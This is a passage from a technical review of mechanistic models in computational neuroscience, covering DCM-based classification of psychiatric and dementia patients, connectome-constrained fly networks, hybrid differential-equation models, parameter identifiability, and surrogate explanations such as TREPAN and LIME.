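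The groups also differed in negative symptoms, such as emotional withdrawal, with average scores of 15.6, 19.6 and 27.9, even though the algorithm had no access to these scores. Medication doses and performance on the task did not differ significantly between the groups, and clusters based on correlations or activity showed no difference in symptoms. These results are encouraging, but two of the groups have fewer than ten members, and the difference in symptoms passed only the conventional threshold of p < 0.05. The groups would be useful to a doctor if they responded to different treatments, but the study had no follow-up data to test this.

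### Predicting the course of depression

In *Predicting individual clinical trajectories of depression with generative embedding*, Frässle, Marquand and colleagues (2020) used scans of 85 people with depression whose symptoms a Dutch study had followed for two years. Of these, 39 recovered quickly, 31 improved gradually and 15 remained depressed. During the scans, participants looked at angry, fearful, sad, happy and neutral faces.

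The model connected six regions that process faces and emotions. The researchers were unsure which connections emotional faces might alter, so they fitted seven versions and averaged the estimates for each person, giving more weight to versions that fitted that person's scan better. This produced 78 parameters. The classifier separated chronic depression from quick recovery with a balanced accuracy of 79 per cent, but accuracy was only 50 per cent when the inputs were correlations and activity from the same regions. With the model's parameters, it separated gradual improvement from quick recovery with 61 per cent accuracy, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and from chronic depression with 47 per cent.

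Frässle and colleagues acknowledge that these two alternatives are weak competitors, because a classifier can also use information from the rest of the brain. An earlier study of the same patients did this with ordinary activation images and reached up to 73 per cent. The mechanistic model improves on that result by about six percentage points.

The figure of 79 per cent also does not show that the classifier did much worse on one group of patients than the other. The reported rates imply that it recognised 38 of the 39 who recovered quickly but only 9 of the 15 who remained depressed, so it would have missed six of the people who most needed early treatment. With so few patients, the true detection rate for chronic depression could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to over four-fifths.

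The classifier's weights can be misleading even when every input has a name, because a connection that has nothing to do with the disease can get a large weight. Suppose the estimate for one connection is the sum of a disease effect and an error, and the estimate for a second connection contains only the same error. The best classifier subtracts the second estimate from the first to cancel the error, so the weights are 1 and −1.

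Frässle and colleagues converted the weights into scores that correct for this. The conversion essentially multiplies the weights by the covariances of the inputs. If the disease effect and the error in the example are independent and each has a variance of 1, the calculation is

first connection: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

second connection: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

In the depression study, the highest-scoring parameters were in B, which describes how emotional faces change the connections. The fixed connections in A and the inputs in C mattered much less. This suggests that how the network responds to emotion, rather than its average connectivity, carries information about a patient's future. However, no single parameter differed significantly between the groups after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence applies to the parameters jointly and is weak for any one connection.

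### Larger samples

Galioulline, Frässle and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Future Depressive Episodes from Resting-State fMRI with Generative Embedding*, applied the approach to 906 people from UK Biobank who had never been depressed. Half of them showed signs of at least one depressive episode in the next three years. The best predictions came from regression DCM, a faster version of DCM that can cover the whole brain. On the fifth of participants held out for testing, about 180 people, the classifier was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a classifier using ordinary correlations. That is a difference of five or six correct predictions. The most informative connections were scattered across the brain, so the result did not point to any particular network.

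*Transformer-aided dynamic causal model for scalable estimation of effective connectivity* (Nag and Uludag, 2024) notes that an ordinary DCM typically handles fewer than ten regions. Counting self-connections, the possible connections grow with the square of the number of regions, from 100 for ten regions to 10,000 for a hundred. Regression DCM gains speed by simplifying the mechanism. It makes the equations linear, assumes a fixed blood-flow response and leaves out B. B contained the parameters that mattered most in the smaller depression study, though a person resting in a scanner has no task that could change the connections.

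The advantage was much larger in a study of dementia. *Early detection of dementia with default-mode network effective connectivity* (Ereira, Waters and colleagues, 2024) compared 81 UK Biobank participants who were diagnosed with dementia after their scan, half of them more than 3.7 years later, with 1,030 similar participants who were not. A DCM of ten regions in the default-mode network, which is active when people rest, had 100 connection parameters. A classifier using 15 of them had an AUC of 0.82. Correlations between the same regions gave an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance, while the volumes of memory-related brain areas gave 0.67 and cognitive tests gave 0.63.

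Ereira and colleagues selected the 15 parameters because they differed between the two groups. Selecting parameters this way can inflate accuracy if the people used for testing are included in the comparison. But a classifier with all 100 parameters reached 0.816, so the selection cannot explain the main result. Selection matters more for their second result, a prediction of how soon the diagnosis would follow. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.53 with 37 selected parameters and 0.36 with all 100.

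It is unclear why the mechanistic model added so much for dementia and so little for depression. Dementia may alter connections more strongly, and the two studies used different models and regions. An independent group would need to repeat the dementia study before anyone could rely on a gap of this size.

*Lateral frontoparietal effective connectivity differentiates and predicts state of consciousness* (2024) reports a dynamic causal model (DCM) of electrical brain activity in people with severe brain injuries. Backward connections from frontal to parietal regions in the left hemisphere distinguished unresponsive patients from healthy people. The result generalised to patients who seemed unresponsive but whose scans showed preserved brain activity.

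*Deep learning reveals a neurocomputational mechanism predicting depression risk in adolescents* (2026) takes its mechanism from an artificial network instead of a DCM. The researchers analysed how the brains of 1,332 young people responded to angry faces at age 19, and adjusted one setting of the network until it reproduced a deficit found in some participants. They then used a marker derived from this setting to predict emotional symptoms at age 23. Predicting which treatment will help a patient would be even more useful, but *Computational approaches to treatment response prediction in major depression*, a 2022 systematic review, found very few studies that had tried this with DCM.

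### Learning rates as clinical features

The same procedure works for behaviour. A researcher can fit Q-learning to each person's choices and give the learning rate α and the parameter β to a classifier. *Understanding mental health through computers* (Castro Martínez and Santamaría-García, 2023) describes such parameters as stand-ins for computations in the brain. It says they can be used only if they have independent effects on the model's predictions and there is enough data.

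Q-learning does not fully meet the first condition. In the earlier example, a person with α = 0.3 and β = 3 picked A, received a reward, and then had a probability of 0.61 of picking A again. A person with α = 0.15 and β = 6 would have the same probability. If both pick A again and get nothing, their probabilities of picking A a third time are 0.47 and 0.48. It therefore takes many trials to distinguish someone who learns quickly but follows the learned values loosely from someone who learns slowly but follows them closely. With few trials, the estimates of α and β can vary widely even if the person has not changed.

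Test-retest reliability measures how stable the estimates are. The same people do the task twice, perhaps a few weeks apart, and the researcher compares the two sets of estimates. In the simplest case,

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If people's true learning rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the errors in their estimates do too, the reliability is 0.5. Doubling the number of trials would roughly halve the error variance and raise the reliability to about 0.67.

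Low reliability limits how accurate any classifier can be. Suppose the average learning rates of patients and healthy people differ by one standard deviation. If the researcher knew everyone's true rate, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify 69 per cent of people correctly. With estimates whose reliability is 0.5, the cut-off would classify 64 per cent correctly. A better classifier could not recover the lost accuracy, because the information is missing from its input.

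Reliability can be low even when the estimates are good, because moods change and people may learn differently once they know the task. High reliability is also not enough to show that the estimates are good. A person who tends to switch after a reward may get the same estimates in both sessions even though α describes their learning poorly.

### What the choice of model costs

What a classifier can learn from a DCM depends on decisions made before fitting. *Robust and Sparse Group Dynamic Causal Modeling via Student-t Parametric Empirical Bayes* (2026) lists four of them: the regions, the inputs, the possible connections and the model of blood flow. The schizophrenia model left out the hippocampus and the basal ganglia, although other studies had found differences there. If two patients differ only in a region outside the model, the classifier may be unable to tell them apart. Scanning more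 patients would not remove this approximation error. Searching the whole brain would avoid the choice of regions, but *Differential Dynamic Causal Nets* (2026) describes a brain-wide search for abnormal connections as still difficult, partly because large networks are hard to model.

A mechanistic model reduces a scan of more than 100,000 voxels to 12 or 22 meaningful numbers, which lowers the classifier's estimation error when a study has only a few dozen participants. This could be one reason why generative embedding did well in the small studies but gained little over correlations in the sample of 906, though differences between the tasks and illnesses could also explain the contrast.

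Accurate classification is weak evidence that the mechanism is right. In the aphasia study, the model without feedback or links between the hemispheres was biologically implausible, yet its parameters classified people with a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent, well above chance. The fitted parameters summarise the scan, so if patients' scans differ from those of healthy people, the parameters of a wrong model will often differ too. For example, an illness might change how blood vessels respond to neural activity, and if the blood-flow part of the model does not capture this change, it may alter the estimated strength of a connection instead. The classifier would still be accurate, but its weights would point to a connection that works normally.

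Researchers can also compare DCMs by their evidence, a measure that rises with how well a model explains the scans and falls with its complexity. Brodersen and colleagues point out that the model with the highest evidence may not be the one that classifies best. If patients differ from healthy people in only a small part of the data, a model that describes that part well and the rest badly may classify better than a model that gives a more accurate account of the brain.

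## What is gained by building known biology into a network?

Generative embedding uses a mechanistic model to prepare the inputs of a separate classifier. Researchers can also build known biology into a network and train the network itself, on recordings or on a task. This other form of the richer-model strategy has three main designs. Some networks take their wiring from anatomy and learn only the remaining parameters. Others start from known differential equations and learn a correction. The most detailed networks simulate nerve cells with their branches and ion channels, and researchers can now train them by gradient descent, the method behind deep learning.

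### Wiring taken from a fly's brain

Anatomists can use an electron microscope to map the neurons in a piece of brain and count the synapses, or contacts, between them. The resulting wiring diagram, a connectome, does not show how strong a synapse is or how quickly a neuron reacts. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used deep learning to fill in these missing values for the circuits a fruit fly uses to detect motion.

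Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The voltage V_i of each neuron follows the equation

τ dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest + Σ w_ij f(V_j) + input_i

Here τ sets how slowly the neuron reacts, and V_rest is its voltage without any input. The function f passes on another neuron's voltage only if it exceeds a threshold. Only the light receptors receive input from outside. The weight of each connection is a product:

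w_ij = strength per synapse × sign × number of synapses

The number of synapses in each connection comes from the connectome. The connection's sign (excitatory or inhibitory) comes mostly from data on the transmitters that each cell type produces, though the researchers had to guess the transmitter for a few types. Training sets the strength per synapse, which is the same for all connections between the same two cell types. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell therefore have twice the effect of five.

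These restrictions greatly reduce what the network has to learn. Each row of the table adds one to those above it.

| Restriction | Parameters to learn |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 billion |
| The circuit repeats across the visual field | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach at most five columns of the eye's grid | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 measured links between cell types exist | 55,185 |
| Weights are proportional to synapse counts | 734 |

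Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of an image moves. They used 23 sequences from the computer-animated film *Sintel*, for which the true motion is known, and no recordings from flies. A second, smaller network converted the neurons' activity into the estimate. It received the activity from one moment at a time, so only the simulated fly circuit could compare successive images.

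The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared their predictions with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had already established whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly when light gets brighter or darker. The median prediction was correct for all 32, and the best single network was correct for 30. But networks with the measured wiring and random values for the other parameters also predicted this preference well, so the training contributed little to this result.

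Training mattered more for motion. The trained networks correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the cells supplying T4 and T5 do not respond selectively to motion. Networks with random parameters predicted the preferred directions poorly, as did trained networks given only information about which cell types connect, without the connections between individual cells. The predictions therefore required both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

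At least one of the model's predictions was wrong. A flash of light lowers the voltage of real Tm4 cells but raises it in the model. Other predictions are still untested, including the suggestion that a cell type called TmY3 belongs to a separate motion pathway.

Wiring data from mammals are also becoming available. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* describes recurrent networks whose starting weights reflect measured connections in a mouse's visual cortex. These networks did better than unconstrained ones on decision-making tasks, although this does not show that they solve the tasks the way a mouse would.

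### Known equations with a learned part

For most circuits there is no complete connectome, but there may be good equations for some of their parts. *Universal differential equations as a unifying modeling language for neuroscience* points out that mechanistic models often become intractable for large systems, while simpler descriptions may leave out too much to generalise well. A compromise is to keep the equations that researchers trust and let a small network learn the rest:

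dx/dt = f_known(x) + g_learned(x)

Suppose that x is the voltage V of a single cell, in millivolts. The cell's resting voltage is −70, and its membrane leaks charge with a time constant of 20 milliseconds:

dV/dt = (−70 − V)/20 + g_learned(V)

At −60 millivolts, the leak lowers the voltage by 0.5 millivolts per millisecond. If the recorded voltage falls by only 0.2, the learned part has to add 0.3. To train it, a researcher runs the equation forward from a recorded starting point, compares the result with the rest of the recording, and adjusts the small network's weights. The researcher can then plot g_learned against V. If the curve is near zero at low voltages and rises once V is above −65 millivolts, the cell may have an additional current that switches on at that voltage, and a physiologist can look for the ion channel responsible.

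This interpretation depends on the known part being right. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds instead of 20, the leak would lower the voltage by 1.0 and the learned part would have to supply 0.8. The total is −0.2 in both cases, so the two models predict the same voltage but imply currents of very different sizes. Modellers can penalise large values of g_learned so that the theory accounts for as much of the data as possible. This penalty selects one of the two models, but the choice comes from the modeller's preference rather than the recordings.

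A physics-informed network puts the theory into the training objective instead. The network produces a curve, V̂(t), and training minimises

error on the recordings + λ × average of (dV̂/dt − f_known(V̂))²

If the curve is at −60 millivolts and falling by 0.4 millivolts per millisecond when the leak equation requires 0.5, the squared difference at that moment is 0.01. The researcher can apply the penalty at any time point, including those without a recording, so it is useful when measurements are sparse. Training can also adjust the equation's parameters, such as the time constant. *Complexity data science* (Emmert-Streib, Cherifi and colleagues, 2024) describes physics-informed networks mainly as a way to estimate such parameters.

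However, a penalty does not force the network to satisfy the equation. As Lee (2025) points out in *Introducing the Neuroexplicit Models Blog*, a network that acquires explicit knowledge only through training is still purely neural and is not guaranteed to satisfy hard constraints. A hybrid equation includes the known part in every simulation, but a large enough learned part can cancel it out.

Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025), in *Jaxley*, built a hybrid model of the mouse retina that connects its parts in sequence instead of adding them. A blurring filter represents the light receptors, and simplified neurons represent the bipolar cells, which relay the receptors' signals. These feed a model of a ganglion cell, the type of cell that sends signals to the brain. Differential equations describe this cell in detail, with all its branches and six kinds of ion channel. The researchers trained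 607 parameters on 15,000 pairs of images and calcium measurements from the cell's branches.

On held-out images, the model's predictions correlated positively with the measurements at 146 of 147 sites, but the correlations were modest, with an average of 0.25 and a maximum of 0.51. When the researchers trained on only a small part of the data, the hybrid model predicted new responses better than a linear model and an ordinary two-layer network, although both fitted the training data more closely. One would expect this if the known biology reduces estimation error. In the model, as in earlier experiments, stimulating one branch did not make the calcium signal spread through the whole cell, even though the researchers had not trained the model directly on this property.

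### Simulations that can be trained like deep networks

Deistler and colleagues used the simulation program Jaxley for the retina. A detailed simulation divides a neuron into many small compartments and calculates the voltage and the state of the ion channels in each. Neuroscientists can rarely measure all the parameters, such as the density of each channel in each branch, so they have to find values that reproduce the recordings.

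Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how a slight change in it would affect the error. Earlier simulators could not calculate these effects efficiently. A researcher could vary one parameter at a time and rerun the simulation, or use a genetic algorithm, which tries many parameter sets, keeps the best ones and changes them randomly. Jaxley uses backpropagation, which calculates the effect of every parameter in one backward pass through a finished simulation.

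Deistler and colleagues simulated 200 milliseconds of activity in a network of 2,000 detailed neurons with a million synapses, which took 21 seconds on one graphics processor. Calculating the gradient for all 3.2 million parameters took 144 seconds. Estimating it by varying the parameters one at a time would have taken more than two years. Across their tests, calculating a gradient took 3 to 20 times as long as running the simulation. It also needs a lot of memory, because the backward pass uses the simulation's intermediate states. Jaxley stores some of these states and recalculates the others, which saves memory but takes more time.

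The advantage of gradient descent over a genetic algorithm depends on the number of parameters. For a simulated neuron with 19 unknown parameters, gradient descent needed almost ten times fewer simulations. But the two methods fitted recordings from four real neurons about equally well when both ran on a graphics processor. With 1,390 parameters, gradient descent found a good fit within 100 steps, while the genetic algorithm's error was still about a hundred times larger after 500.

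Deistler and colleagues also trained a network with 64 detailed neurons in its middle layer to recognise handwritten digits. The network had about 106,000 parameters and classified 94.2 per cent of new digits correctly, which was better than a linear classifier but slightly worse than an ordinary network with 64 units in the same place. The researchers suggest that the detailed neurons' all-or-nothing spikes may be harder to train or may carry less information. If the only goal is to recognise digits, the biological detail increases computing time and slightly reduces accuracy.

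Longer tasks are a particular problem because the equations advance in steps of a small fraction of a millisecond, while an animal's decision may take several seconds. Half a second of a working-memory task required 20,000 steps. Deistler and colleagues fitted recordings of up to one second and say that training on much longer simulations is challenging.

### Different mechanisms can fit the same data

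In all three designs, the fitted parameters have biological names. The names are only useful if the data single out the parameters' values, a property called identifiability. Suppose a neuron receives a signal x through two pathways whose effects add:

y = ax + bx

If the response y is always 5x, pathway strengths of 2 and 3 fit the data perfectly, but so do strengths of 4 and 1. More recordings of the same kind can't distinguish the two models, because y depends only on the sum of the strengths. Silencing the second pathway would distinguish them, because the response would be 2x in the first model and 4x in the second.

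A fitting method may still return a single answer. Ridge regression, for example, gives 2.5 and 2.5 every time. A researcher might think this consistency makes the estimate reliable, but the prediction of 2.5x after silencing is wrong for both circuits.

The fly networks had the same problem despite their detailed wiring. A cell type called T4c preferred upward motion in some of the 50 versions, as it does in real flies, but it preferred downward motion in others and had no preferred direction in a third group. Their average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the first two groups differed by less than 0.4 per cent. Lappalainen and colleagues traced the reversal to two types of inhibitory cell, Mi4 and Mi9, which had swapped their preferences for light and dark in the networks where T4c preferred the wrong direction. A researcher who had trained only one network could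 easily have reported the wrong mechanism. Task performance gave some guidance, since networks with lower errors tended to be more realistic in how selectively their cells responded to direction.

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that sparse wiring makes this problem less severe, because a circuit with fewer connections has fewer ways to do a task. To test this, they took artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, copied the wiring of one into another, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 per cent did. If the copy also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The fly model falls somewhere between having the wiring alone and having these estimates too, because synapse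 counts give the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types but not their absolute strengths.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the question more generally with pairs of artificial networks. The teacher network represents the brain. The student network has the same wiring but starts with different values for its neurons' and synapses' physical properties, and learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. They found that the wiring was often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task. The fly model may have been a favourable case because it has sparse connections and parameters that hundreds of cells share.

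Fitting a network directly to recordings can also lead to the wrong mechanism, because researchers can usually record only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*. They simulated two circuits that add up an incoming signal over time and store the total.

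One circuit is a line attractor, in which a pattern of activity keeps itself going. Each pattern in such a circuit fades with a time constant of

τ / |1 − λ|

where τ is the time constant of a single neuron and λ, an eigenvalue of the wiring, is how strongly the pattern excites itself. If τ is 20 milliseconds and λ is 0.99, the memory lasts about two seconds. With λ at exactly 1, it would last indefinitely. The other circuit is a feedforward chain, where each stage passes the signal to the next. All its eigenvalues are zero, so each stage forgets within about 20 milliseconds, but a chain of 100 stages can still hold a signal for about two seconds.

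Qian and colleagues recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to the recordings. The model reproduced both sets of recordings very well, but it identified both circuits as line attractors. In each case, the model's slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. Earlier studies had treated a ratio of two as evidence for a line attractor.

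The size of the fitted model explains the error. A chain of five stages could hold a signal for only about a tenth of a second, so a model with five variables needs a self-sustaining pattern to reproduce a two-second memory. The conditions were also better than in a real experiment, since Qian and colleagues knew the input exactly. They found that partial recordings of nonlinear networks could produce other spurious mechanisms, such as additional stable states and self-sustaining rhythms. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* likewise warns that a model can reconstruct neural activity well without capturing the process that generated it.

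### Ways to narrow down the mechanism

Intervening in the circuit is the most direct way to tell such mechanisms apart. In the two-pathway example, silencing one pathway once is enough. For the memory circuits, an experimenter could briefly push the activity and see how long the effect lasts. A push along a line attractor's self-sustaining pattern changes the remembered value permanently, whereas a push to the last stage of a chain fades within tens of milliseconds. Qian and colleagues consider such direct perturbations the primary way to validate a proposed attractor.

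Researchers can also use perturbations during training. In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, a study of courtship in fruit flies, researchers silenced one type of visual neuron at a time and recorded how the males behaved. When they trained a network on data from these flies, they switched off the matching unit in the network. Only this step tied particular units to particular cell types. They report that the units' responses to artificial images largely matched recordings from five real cell types, although the network had learned only from behaviour.

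Stimulation can help too. In simulated circuits, *Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks* found that it brought estimated connection strengths closer to the true ones. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes a way to estimate the causal effects of neurons on one another. Unlike ordinary correlations, these estimates approach the true values as the data grow, even when unrecorded neurons influence several of the recorded ones.

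Known biology can also make a model better at predicting the effects of unseen perturbations. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares a standard recurrent network with networks that have spiking neurons and separate groups of excitatory and inhibitory cells. Optogenetic perturbations use light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. Some of the biological constraints improved the predictions, both in simulations and in recordings from mice, but others did not, so a modeller has to test each constraint separately.

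Recording more neurons is another option, especially when the wiring is known. According to the same theory of teacher and student networks, presented at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's. Researchers can also use the theory to rank neurons by how useful they would be to record.

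This is compatible with the result of Qian and colleagues, who recorded 5 per cent of the neurons and were misled, because their fitted model had no information about the wiring. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million connection weights. If the weights are known and only each neuron's gain and threshold are unknown, there are 2,000 numbers left to find, and each recorded neuron also provides information about the cells connected to it. However, the student in these simulations has exactly the right wiring. Real connectomes contain errors and leave out some influences, such as chemicals that spread between cells, so real circuits may require more recordings.

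If no further experiment is possible, a researcher can report all the parameter sets that fit, instead of only the best one. Simulation-based inference does this for models that are easy to simulate but whose probabilities are hard to calculate:

1. Choose a plausible range for each parameter.
2. Draw many parameter sets from these ranges and simulate the data that each would produce.
3. Train a network on these examples to estimate how probable different parameter sets are, given the data.
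4. Apply the network to the real recording and report the whole distribution.

If two pathways can each have a strength from 0 to 5, the result would be a narrow ridge from (0, 5) to (5, 0). The sum of the strengths is known precisely, but the first strength could be anything from 0 to 5. The predicted response after silencing the second pathway could therefore be anything from 0 to 5x, so the researcher can see that this experiment is worth doing.

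The method needs many simulations, and Deistler and colleagues say it does not scale to models with many parameters. For their neuron model with 1,390 parameters, they used gradients to sample parameter sets that fit the data. Training a network many times takes less computation, but the resulting networks can miss some solutions. All 50 fly networks, for example, started from the same parameter values. None of these methods can reveal a mechanism that the model leaves out. If the true circuit has a third pathway that the model lacks, the ridge will not include that circuit.

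### What correct and incorrect constraints do

A correct constraint rules out wrong models before training, so a smaller sample is enough to choose among the rest. For example, the retina model had an advantage when there was little training data. That advantage should shrink as the sample grows, because a flexible network can eventually learn the same regularities from the recordings. The retina model's advantage over the two-layer network was statistically significant in three of five tests.

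An incorrect constraint adds approximation error. Lappalainen and colleagues tested how far they could simplify the cell types in the fly network. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type, and the four T5 subtypes into another, did not worsen its predictions. But when they merged all the cells into three types (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions became about as poor as those of networks with random parameters. The wiring was still correct, but cells that behave differently had to share properties.

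Some incorrect constraints are harder to notice because they do not affect the fit. Suppose the first pathway in the example has a strength of 5 and the second, which is inhibitory, has a strength of −2, so the response is 3x. A model that assumes both pathways are excitatory can fit this perfectly, for example with strengths of 2 and 1. But it cannot predict more than 3x after the second pathway is silenced, while the true response is 5x. Held-out recordings would not expose the mistake unless they included a perturbation.

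For the same reason, a biological name does not make a parameter informative. When Deistler and colleagues sampled the parameter sets that fitted their simulated neuron, the voltage at every branch limited the density of one type of sodium channel, about 400 micrometres from the cell body, to a narrow range. Elsewhere in the cell, very different channel densities produced nearly the same voltages. A single best fit would also have given a precise number for each of these densities, but those numbers would mostly have reflected the starting values and the range the researchers allowed.

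## When can an approximate model be trusted as an explanation?

The fourth strategy fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the outputs of an accurate one. The original model is unchanged and still makes the predictions, so they stay as accurate. But people use the surrogate to explain the original, and what they learn from it may not be true of the original.

Engineers use "surrogate" differently. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) reserve it for a fast emulator of a slow simulation, such as one of airflow. An emulator can be as hard to interpret as a deep network, so engineers may need a second model to explain it, and the errors of the two models can add up. If the emulator gives the same yes-or-no answer as the simulation in 95 per cent of cases, and the explanation matches the emulator in 90 per cent, the explanation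 may match the simulation in only 85 per cent.

### A decision tree for a whole network

A trained network can classify any input, so a researcher can collect as many of its answers as they like. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this in 1996 to turn a network into a decision tree. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

1. Replace the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers.
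2. Invent additional examples and run the network on them too.
3. Choose the question that best separates the examples by the network's answers, such as whether a patient is over 60. A question can also have the form "Are at least two of these three conditions true?"
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at the branch where a further question could raise fidelity the most.
5. Stop when every branch almost certainly contains only one answer, or when the tree has 15 questions.

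An ordinary decision tree divides its data at every question, so after four even splits of 300 patients, each branch has fewer than 20. The next question may then reflect chance patterns in those few patients. TREPAN avoided this problem by inventing examples, so that it considered at least 1,000 for each question.

The algorithm scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network differ, and it extends the branch with the highest score first. A branch that receives 40 per cent of cases and differs from the network on 10 per cent of them scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that receives 10 per cent of cases and differs on half of them scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the algorithm extends it before the other.

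Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on four tasks with two possible answers each. One was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Best tree trained on the data | Tree extracted from the network | Fidelity of the extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
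| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the trees trained directly on the data in all four tasks, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. They were also small, averaging 9 to 12 questions, while one ordinary algorithm produced a tree with 155 for the protein task. Training a network first can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who only wants a tree.

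One weakness of TREPAN is that it draws each feature's value separately when it generates an example. It may combine the age of the youngest patient with the blood pressure of the oldest. The network was never trained on such a patient, but its output for that example still influences the tree.

Later methods have not clearly improved on this approach. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) compared TREPAN with four other ways of extracting rules from networks, using 15 datasets and eight measures, including fidelity and the number of rules. It did not find enough evidence to call any of the five superior.

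*Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (Srinivasan, Vig and Bain, 2018) describes a dilemma in using a surrogate to explain a whole network. An exact copy in logical rules may be no easier to understand than the network, while an approximate copy may be inaccurate for some inputs. Larger networks make both problems worse. One way to avoid the dilemma is to explain a single prediction at a time.

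### A linear model for one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It can explain a prediction of any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. For an input x and a model f, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. In the usual version, g is a linear model, Ω rules out more than a fixed number of features, and the mismatch is

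L = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum covers altered versions of the input, z. To explain how a model classifies a text, LIME deletes random words and records how the prediction changes. With a picture, it greys out patches. The weight π_x(z) is larger for versions that resemble the original:

π_x(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between z and x, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a version at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78, and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.

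A small example with numbers instead of words shows what "near x" means. Suppose that the model is f = x₁ × x₂ and the input is (1, 2), so the output is 2. The best linear approximation close to this point is the tangent:

g = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2

At (1.1, 2.1), g gives 2.30 and the model gives 2.31, but at (3, 4), g gives 8 and the model gives 12. The explanation "x₁ matters twice as much as x₂" therefore holds for small changes around (1, 2) but not at (3, 4), where the tangent is 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 12.

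The size of the neighbourhood can also change the explanation. For the model f = x³ and the input 0, a line fitted to the outputs at −0.1 and 0.1 has a slope of 0.01, so x appears not to matter. A line fitted to the outputs at −2 and 2 has a slope of 4. The user has to choose σ, so an explanation is incomplete unless it states the σ used.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose explanations they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to use at most ten words to judge any review of a book or DVD. On average, LIME found more than 90 per cent of the words these models used. LIME can therefore recover a simple explanation where one exists, but this test doesn't show whether it works as well for a deep network that combines thousands of inputs.

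Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where no explanation of this form can be faithful. A model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro" responds to the colour of the entire picture, so greying out patches will not reveal the reason. A linear explanation can also fail if the model curves sharply even close to the input. A user of LIME can at least detect the second problem by measuring how well g matches f on the altered inputs.

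Several local explanations may match the model equally well. Srinivasan and colleagues encountered this with networks whose inputs were logical statements, for example that a molecule contains a certain kind of ring. They chose between these explanations using experts' judgements of which concepts were relevant. This brings theory into the surrogate, but the experts know about the chemistry, not about the network, so they may prefer a plausible explanation to one that describes what the network computes.

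### Fidelity and truth

A surrogate with high fidelity can still give wrong answers. Its accuracy depends partly on which model is right when it and the network disagree. If the network is right in 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases and the surrogate agrees with it in 90 per cent, the surrogate could be right in anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent.

A surrogate that corrects the network's mistakes predicts better but explains the network less well. For the promoters, the extracted tree disagreed with the network in 14.3 per cent of cases, and the network was 3 percentage points more accurate. The tree was therefore right and the network wrong in about 5.7 per cent of cases. The network was wrong in 9.4 per cent of cases overall, so the tree gave the correct answer for about 60 per cent of the network's mistakes. For this reason, the tree usually could not show why the network had misclassified a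 piece of DNA. By the same calculation, the tree for heart disease corrected only about 10 per cent of the network's mistakes.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. COMPAS seems to depend on age and criminal history in a nonlinear way. A linear model cannot reproduce that relationship, so it may use race, which is correlated with both in these data, to make up part of the difference.

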